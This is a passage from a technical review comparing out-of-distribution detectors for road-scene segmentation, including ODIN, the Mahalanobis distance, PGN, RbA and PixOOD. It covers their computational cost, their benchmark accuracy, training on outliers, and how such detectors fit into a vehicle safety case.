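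| Seconds per image | P6000, 2021 | 2020 study | RTX 3090, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1.17 | 1.52 | 0.0245 |
| Entropy | – | 2.39 | 0.0245 |
| ODIN | 16.74 | 19.63 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.60 | 72.54 | – |

A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 900 metres in the 63.60 seconds that the Mahalanobis distance took for one image.

ODIN took 14, 13 and 25 times as long as the plain network, far longer than its three passes should take. In the 2020 study, entropy took 0.87 seconds longer than the maximum softmax probability, although it needs only about 40 million logarithms, which a GPU can compute in milliseconds. Some of the scoring probably ran on the CPU, or inefficiently in some other way, which may help explain ODIN's long running time.

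On the RTX 3090, the 24.5 milliseconds for the plain network look too short, because the much lighter network in *DenseHybrid* took 60.9 milliseconds on the same model of GPU with images of the same size. A GPU runs commands in the background, so a timer that doesn't wait for them to finish measures only how long the program took to issue them. If that happened here, part of the first forward pass was counted in ODIN's time, and the true ratio is well below 25.

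The number of operations is a poor predictor of running time. Grcić and colleagues timed a detector that standardizes the top logit of each pixel. The detector added 0.15% to the number of operations but 24% to the running time.

### One covariance matrix or nineteen

The Mahalanobis distance requires computation for each image, plus a one-off pass over the labelled training images to estimate the means and covariances. A single pass is enough if the program keeps running sums of the feature vectors and of their products. For the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes, at 1.17 seconds each, the forward passes take about an hour. With 256 features and 19 classes, storing the means takes 19 KiB, and even 19 separate covariance matrices take less than 5 MiB.

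The cost per image depends on whether the classes share a covariance matrix. Take the same 256 × 512 feature map, which has 131,072 locations. Multiplying one feature vector by a 256 × 256 matrix takes 65,536 multiplications. Doing this for every class and location takes

$$131{,}072 \times 19 \times 65{,}536 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}$$

multiplications. With a shared covariance, most of this work is unnecessary, as expanding the squared distance shows:

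$$d_c(f) = f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - 2\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the program computes it once per location. It can compute the vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the last term in advance, which leaves 256 multiplications per class. The total falls to about $9 \times 10^9$ multiplications, roughly 18 times fewer.

The benchmark couldn't use this shortcut if its code follows the published formula, which gives each class its own matrix. But the missing shortcut doesn't explain a minute per image. A P6000 peaks at about 12 trillion operations per second, and at that speed the arithmetic for scoring all two million pixels of a large image class by class would take less than half a second. Most of the measured time therefore probably went into moving data or into slow code, and a careful implementation should be many times faster.

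### Why the distance ran out of memory

At 256 × 512 locations, the features take 128 MiB. If the code first enlarges them to 1024 × 2048 pixels, they take 2 GiB, and the arithmetic also grows 16-fold. It is much cheaper to score the small map and enlarge the scores, as Angus and colleagues did. (The results differ slightly, because the distance does not change linearly between neighbouring locations.)

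They used a separate mean for every class at every position, which must have greatly worsened the memory shortage that kept them from running the method on DeepLabv3+. In the example, those means alone would take 19 × 128 MiB, or about 2.4 GiB, compared with 19 KiB for one mean per class. Subtracting all of them from the features at once would create another 2.4 GiB of differences. On PSPNet, cutting the features from 512 to 32 made the means 16 times smaller and each covariance matrix 256 times smaller. Chan and colleagues, whose formula has one mean per class, did run the method on a DeepLabv3+ network.

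Adding the input perturbation would require, as in ODIN, a backward pass, a second forward pass, a second round of distances and memory for the stored activations. The full method of Lee and colleagues needs even more computation because it computes a separate perturbation for each layer it scores. With four layers, it needs four backward passes and four extra forward passes, although those for the early layers cover only part of the network. The benchmark's 63.60 seconds presumably include no perturbation.

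### PGN's small addition

PGN raises 256 features and 19 probabilities to a power at each location and adds up the results. On the example feature map, this takes about 36 million powers. The Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance takes some 250 times that many multiplications. Maag and Riedlinger timed both versions of PGN together on a Quadro P6000. The table gives seconds per frame, with the standard deviation across Cityscapes images.

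| Method | WideResNet38 | SEResNeXt50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 3.02 ± 0.18 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| PGN-oh and PGN-uni | 3.05 ± 0.16 | 1.09 ± 0.05 |
| Dropout, 25 samples | 7.52 ± 0.35 | 2.31 ± 0.10 |

The added 0.03 and 0.01 seconds are smaller than the variation between frames, so the exact overhead is uncertain, but it is clearly much smaller than dropout's.

PGN's relative overhead is small partly because the networks are slow. They take 3.02 and 1.08 seconds per frame, about 75 and 27 times the 40 milliseconds available at 25 frames per second. If a faster network met that target on the same GPU, the extra 10 to 30 milliseconds for PGN would take up a quarter to three quarters of the available time. A better implementation, or computing only one of the two scores, would presumably reduce the extra time.

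The times in this table aren't comparable with those for ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, because the plain network took 3.02 seconds here and 1.17 seconds in the benchmark, on the same GPU model and type of network. Some of the benchmark's images are smaller, at 1280 × 720 pixels, which may explain part of the gap. It is safer to compare each method's time with that of the plain network. PGN takes about 1.01 times as long as the plain network, ODIN 13 to 14 times and the Mahalanobis distance 48 to 54 times on the older measurements.

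### Timings on vehicle hardware

de Martino and colleagues know of no earlier systematic measurements of speed and energy use for this kind of detector on embedded computers for cars or trains. They tested PixOOD, a different detector, on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer with a GPU. PixOOD does contain a small Mahalanobis distance. For each class, it describes a patch of the image by two numbers, fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to them and scores how well the patch fits.

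With images shrunk to 640 pixels on the longer side, the original code took 234.7 milliseconds per frame. The Gaussian scoring took most of that time, even though its covariance matrices are only 2 × 2, because the code sent the data to the CPU and processed the classes one at a time. Moving this step to the GPU cut the total to 62.1 milliseconds. Compiling the whole pipeline for the hardware and using 16-bit numbers cut it further to 13.34 milliseconds (75 frames per second), excluding image loading. The slow Mahalanobis timings in the benchmark may have a similar cause.

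The compiled version looks up each score in a precomputed grid of 200 × 200 values per class, which is possible with two numbers but not with 256. The full Mahalanobis distance would therefore need matrix products instead, which GPUs handle well. ODIN would probably be the hardest of the three to compile, because the compiled program would have to include the backward pass. PGN needs only powers and sums.

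Shrinking the image saves a lot of time with any detector, since reducing the width from 2,048 to 640 pixels removes about 90% of the pixels. But it can remove small obstacles. On railway scenes, going from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered the average precision of one version of PixOOD from 56.8% to 10.6%, and of another version from 43.6% to only 39.5%.

### Data needed beforehand

ODIN's original tuning procedure requires OOD images and a lot of computing. At the benchmark's 16.74 seconds per image, trying all 210 of Liang and colleagues' settings on 100 road images would take about four days. Reusing the first forward pass, which all the settings share, and the gradient, which depends only on the temperature, would cut this by about two thirds. Tuning on known images alone needs no OOD data but was unreliable on whole images.

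The plain Mahalanobis distance has nothing to tune, but it requires the labelled training data, which a user of the trained network may not have. Adding the perturbation and the layer weights would also require validation images.

PGN needs neither OOD data nor training data to compute a score, but the user must still choose the exponent $p$. Tuning on in-distribution images is unreliable here too, since tuning PGN-uni to find errors on Cityscapes would lead to a very small $p$, which worked poorly on LostAndFound.

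All three detectors also need a threshold. Images containing only known objects are enough to set it for a chosen false alarm rate, but setting it to detect a chosen share of unknown objects requires images that contain such objects.

| Detector | Passes per image | Main extra memory | Data needed beforehand | Conditions on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 1 forward | Almost none | None with a fixed temperature; OOD images to tune it | Access to the logits |
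| ODIN | 2 forward, 1 backward | Activations of most layers | OOD images, or known images with less reliable results | Gradients back to the image |
| Mahalanobis | 1 forward | Feature map and class statistics | Labelled training images | Access to the features, and few enough of them for the matrices |
| Mahalanobis with one perturbation | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same, plus activations of most layers | Labelled training images and validation images | Access to the features and gradients back to the image |
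| PGN | 1 forward | Feature map | None with a fixed exponent; OOD images to tune it | A convolution as the last layer, and access to its inputs |

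## Would a better network or training on outliers help more than a better score?

ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and PGN use the segmentation network as it is. Other detectors replace the network or retrain it, often with outlier exposure, which means training on objects from another dataset that stand in for unknown ones. On RoadObstacle21, the best of these detectors reach an AuPRC of about 95%, while none of the three post-hoc scores exceeds 23%. The network, the training and the score each explain part of that gap.

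### Three detectors that change more than the score

Maximized Entropy, introduced in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, keeps softmax entropy as its score but retrains the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar things. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk took a network already trained on Cityscapes and trained it for four more epochs. In each epoch they mixed 297 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, into the 2,975 Cityscapes images, using only photographs without any Cityscapes class. (They added whole photographs, whereas some later methods paste single objects into street scenes.) Cityscapes pixels keep the usual cross-entropy loss. For COCO pixels the loss is

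$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k$$

which is the uniform-label loss that GradNorm and PGN-uni start from at test time. With three classes, it is 2.03 for probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and falls to its minimum of 1.10 when all three are equal. Training therefore pushes the network towards indecision on these pixels.

*RbA* ("rejected by all"; Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) uses Mask2Former, a network that predicts a set of soft regions called masks, with class probabilities for each mask, instead of classifying each pixel separately. A pixel's score $L_k$ for class $k$ adds up the probabilities of that class over all masks, weighted by how strongly the pixel belongs to each. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to sum to one, so a pixel can score low for every class. The OOD score is $-\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$, and a higher value means the pixel is more likely to be OOD.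 A road pixel with 1 for road and 0 for everything else gets −0.76, while an unknown pixel with 0.05 for two classes and 0 for the rest gets −0.10. A pixel on the border between road and car, with 0.5 for each, gets −0.92 and causes no false alarm. A score based only on the highest class would have placed it between the other two. For outlier exposure, the researchers paste COCO objects into Cityscapes images and retrain 0.21% of the parameters to lower the class scores on those objects.

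*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) trains on known pixels only. It uses DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder trained on unlabelled images, and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. For each patch and class, it computes two numbers, a logit from a small network and the distance from the patch's features to the nearest of several representative feature vectors. One mean per class, as in the Mahalanobis distance, was not enough, because a car's wheels and windscreen have very different features. PixOOD then compares the density of these two numbers under a Gaussian fitted to known patches with their density under a very broad Gaussian that represents everything else. It converts the ratio into a calibrated score, so that a threshold of 0.95 should flag 5% of known pixels.

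Shoeb and colleagues give these results for the three detectors and PGN:

| Detector | Outlier data | RoadObstacle21, AuPRC | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 | LostAndFound, AuPRC | LostAndFound, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 0.1% | 79.3% | 22.6% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 0.3% | 85.1% | 4.5% |
| RbA | No | 87.9% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Maximized Entropy | Yes | 85.1% | 0.8% | 77.9% | 9.7% |
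| PGN | No | 16.5% | 19.7% | 69.3% | 9.8% |

The gap is very large on RoadObstacle21 and moderate on LostAndFound, where the roads resemble those in Cityscapes. On LostAndFound, PGN's FPR95 is about the same as Maximized Entropy's and less than half of RbA's.

The gap between the two RbA rows probably overstates how much training on outliers helps. Nayal and colleagues report 91.8% with outliers and 87.8% without, a gain of only four points when both versions use the Swin-B backbone. Shoeb and colleagues say RbA used the larger Swin-L, which may explain their higher figure for the version with outliers.

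The top results have changed little since that survey. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 95.3% as the best average precision on RoadObstacle21, so newer detectors can't score much higher on this test set.

### How much comes from the network?

The RbA experiments allow an unusually direct comparison because Nayal and colleagues also tested an older score, MaxLogit, on the same network, Mask2Former. MaxLogit uses the highest class score before softmax, and a low value means OOD. On RoadAnomaly, the older collection of 60 images, MaxLogit had an average precision of 77.3% and RbA without outlier training had 78.5%, a gain of about one point. RbA helped more with the hardest pixels, lowering the FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8%.

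Changing the backbone had a far larger effect. These are the average precisions of RbA on the same images:

| Backbone | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| ResNet101 | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| MViT | 57.2% | 73.1% |
| MixT | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| Swin-B | 78.5% | 85.4% |

Most of the published results for ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and PGN use the WideResNet38 backbone. With that backbone, RbA did no better than the Mahalanobis distance did on an ordinary segmentation network, where Nayal and colleagues list it at 22.9%. So the mask-based design does not by itself make unknown objects stand out. The three best backbones are all transformers, but the researchers kept the settings they had used for Swin-B, which may have put the other backbones at a disadvantage.

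Shoeb and colleagues tested simple scores on a DINOv2 encoder with a standard decoder, which reached an average IoU of 83% on Cityscapes.

| Score | Outlier data | RoadObstacle21, AuPRC | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 | LostAndFound, AuPRC | LostAndFound, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | No | 42.73% | 4.26% | 60.19% | 12.88% |
| Entropy | No | 42.73% | 4.27% | 36.87% | 14.86% |
| Maximized Entropy | Yes | 81.51% | 0.99% | 85.42% | 1.15% |

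MaxLogit and entropy have the same AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 to the second decimal. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, because the two scores rank pixels differently. They differ by 23 points on LostAndFound, and their component-level F1 on RoadObstacle21 is 21.9% and 15.0%. The table doesn't show which entry would be wrong, so the comparison of these two scores has to rely on LostAndFound.

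If the entropy figure is right, the new network raised entropy's AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 from 20.6% with WideResNet38 to 42.7%. On LostAndFound, the AuPRC fell from 52.0% to 36.9%. The FPR95 fell by half or more on both sets. A better encoder seems to help with unfamiliar roads and the hardest unknown pixels, but it does not stop some known pixels from getting some of the highest entropy scores. The encoder, decoder and pretraining data all changed at once, so the test can't show which mattered.

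PixOOD also uses DINOv2 and doesn't train on outliers. Its AuPRC is 88.9% on RoadObstacle21, 46 points higher than MaxLogit's, and 85.1% on LostAndFound, almost the same as that of Maximized Entropy on DINOv2. A better score therefore helped about as much as training on outliers. The networks on top of the encoder differ, and PixOOD can be set to look only for departures from the class "road", which suits both test sets. Even so, the size of the gap over MaxLogit makes it unlikely that only the network matters.

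### Distances on stronger features

PixOOD's success suggests that the Mahalanobis distance might gain more from a new encoder than ODIN or PGN would. Shoeb and colleagues did not include a plain Mahalanobis distance in the DINOv2 test, so the closest evidence comes from related methods.

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) scores a feature vector by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training features, so it needs no Gaussian assumption. It takes its features from supervised segmentation networks. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists this method's average precision on RoadAnomaly as 85.6%, slightly higher than RbA's best result there, 85.4% with Swin-B and training on outliers. The 2025 paper's own method sorts the features of each image into five clusters and flags a cluster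 if more than 30% of its pixels have a top logit below 1.5. It got 50.0% with InternImage-L, a large convolutional network, and 37.3% with a network half the size.

Gaussian densities can also work well on DINOv2 features. In *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024), a small module called UEM learns one distribution for known pixels and another for stand-in unknown ones. It scores each pixel by the log-ratio of the two, minus the segmentation network's highest class logit. This resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance, but its comparison distribution comes from outliers. The version with Gaussian mixtures reached 88.3% on RoadObstacle21, and a version with an ordinary classifier reached 94.4%. These results suggest that distances and densities work well on strong features but probably need more than one centre per class.

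A foundation model can also replace the street-scene network. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a general segmentation model, to outline the road. They prompt it with three points on the road, two non-road points above it, and a box around the bottom 70% of the image. The OOD score is one minus SAM 2's confidence that a pixel is road. Its AuPRC was 51.3% on RoadObstacle21, about three times PGN's, and 71.5% on LostAndFound, only slightly above PGN's.

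On RoadAnomaly21 the same score got 14.6%, roughly the chance level, because it also marks buildings and sky as foreign. It is also very sensitive to the prompt. On LostAndFound, the AuPRC was 4.5% with a single point on the road and 24.5% without the box. Varghese and colleagues compared these prompts on LostAndFound, so their result there may be somewhat optimistic. Their RoadObstacle21 result is more convincing because that dataset's labels are hidden.

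### What outlier training adds, and what it costs

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk provide the cleanest measurement of outlier exposure because they keep the network and the score fixed. On the unfiltered LostAndFound test set, retraining with outliers raised the AuPRC of entropy from 46% to 76% and lowered its FPR95 from 35% to 9%. On the same network before retraining, ODIN had an AuPRC of 46% and the Mahalanobis distance 48%, so retraining helped far more than switching to either score.

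Training on outliers helps less as the network improves. In the RbA experiments, it added 30 points with WideResNet38 but only seven with Swin-B. It also doesn't guarantee good results. PEBAL, which trains on outliers, had an average precision of 64% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound but an AuPRC of only 5% on RoadObstacle21.

The main criticism of training on outliers concerns the objects chosen to stand in for anomalies. Vojíř and colleagues argue that choosing them amounts to assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the idea of an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a detector may overfit to the objects it has seen, and note that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of outliers affects the results. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk provide some evidence that the choice matters. They found that the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes were too uniform to serve as stand-ins,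 and that detectors trained on them failed to generalize to LostAndFound. They also acknowledge that some of their COCO objects resemble the test objects, as cats resemble dogs. Such similarities could partly explain a good benchmark result, and the detector might do worse on a real road when it meets an object less like the ones it was trained on.

Defenders can reply that the stand-ins need not match the real unknowns, because a network trained on many different objects may learn what objects in general look like and so recognize a new one on the road. The high scores on RoadObstacle21, which has 31 types of obstacle, give this some support. But PixOOD scores nearly as high without training on outliers.

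Retraining can also harm the main task. On Mask2Former, PEBAL's training lowered the average IoU on Cityscapes from 82.3% to 75.3%, while RbA's left it at 82.2%. However, Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points for RbA and 1.6 for Maximized Entropy. The original Maximized Entropy paper reports a drop from 90% to 89% on its main network but from 80% to 76% on a weaker one. Unknown objects are rare, so a car would be affected by this drop on almost every frame but benefit from the training only occasionally.

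UEM avoids this problem by freezing the segmentation network and training only the added module on outliers, so the predicted classes stay exactly the same. Outlier exposure therefore need not harm the main task, but it still depends on the choice of stand-in outliers.

### When a post-hoc score is the better choice

Given these results, a developer who can choose the network and has suitable outliers has little reason to rely on ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance or PGN alone. Many developers have less freedom, for example because a supplier delivered the network with fixed weights or because their team has already tested and approved it. Retraining an approved network would change its predictions for ordinary cars and pedestrians, so the team would have to repeat its tests.

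RbA depends on Mask2Former, whose attention-based decoder most existing networks lack. Shoeb and colleagues also consider the Swin-L backbone, which has about 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use in a car. A post-hoc score works on a smaller network that is already running, and PGN adds very little computation.

Post-hoc scores can also be useful as inputs to a second stage. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained a logistic regression to recognize false detections from their size, shape and softmax statistics. They counted missed objects and false detections on LostAndFound, treating any overlap with an object as a hit:

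| Network | Errors without the filter | Errors with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,242 | 714 |
| Retrained on outliers | 940 | 598 |

The filter alone removed more errors than retraining alone, without changing the network. However, it needed labelled examples of true and false detections, which came from LostAndFound itself, so it would probably do worse on a different kind of road. PGN scores would suit such a filter, since gradient features improved the detection of wrong segments on Cityscapes. The Mahalanobis distance could also help because it does not rely on the network's confidence.

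### What a safety case requires

Safety engineers judge a detector by its role in the whole vehicle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers build a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. That environment is part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers vouch for the system. If the vehicle leaves that domain, the argument no longer holds, so the vehicle needs a monitor to detect when this happens.

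An input can lie outside this domain, as a Chinese traffic sign does for a car developed for Europe. It can also lie inside the domain but be so rare that the network never learned it properly. A crate on a public road is the second kind, since any realistic domain for public roads includes lost cargo. An alarm on a snowy road is false if the developers approved the car for snow, and correct if they excluded it. The benchmarks can't distinguish these two cases because they count every alarm on a road surface as an error.

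Hodge and colleagues also describe how developers derive requirements for each component from the hazards it could cause, and how independent testers check them before deployment. For a road detector, such a requirement might state how large an obstacle the detector must find, at what distance, and how often it may miss one. AuPRC can't show whether a detector meets such a requirement, because it averages over all thresholds and the car uses only one. PixOOD's calibrated score is more useful here, because an engineer can choose what share of known pixels it may flag. But the calibration comes from training data, so it could be wrong on a new road surface, just as a fixed threshold on the Mahalanobis distance can be.

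After deployment, the system has to keep checking that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and log any violations. The developers must also specify in advance what the vehicle does when the monitor raises an alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the underlying problem. ODIN produces three or more false regions per image on RoadObstacle21, so braking at every alert would be unworkable. The vehicle would need a second check before acting on an alert, such as a depth sensor or agreement over several frames.
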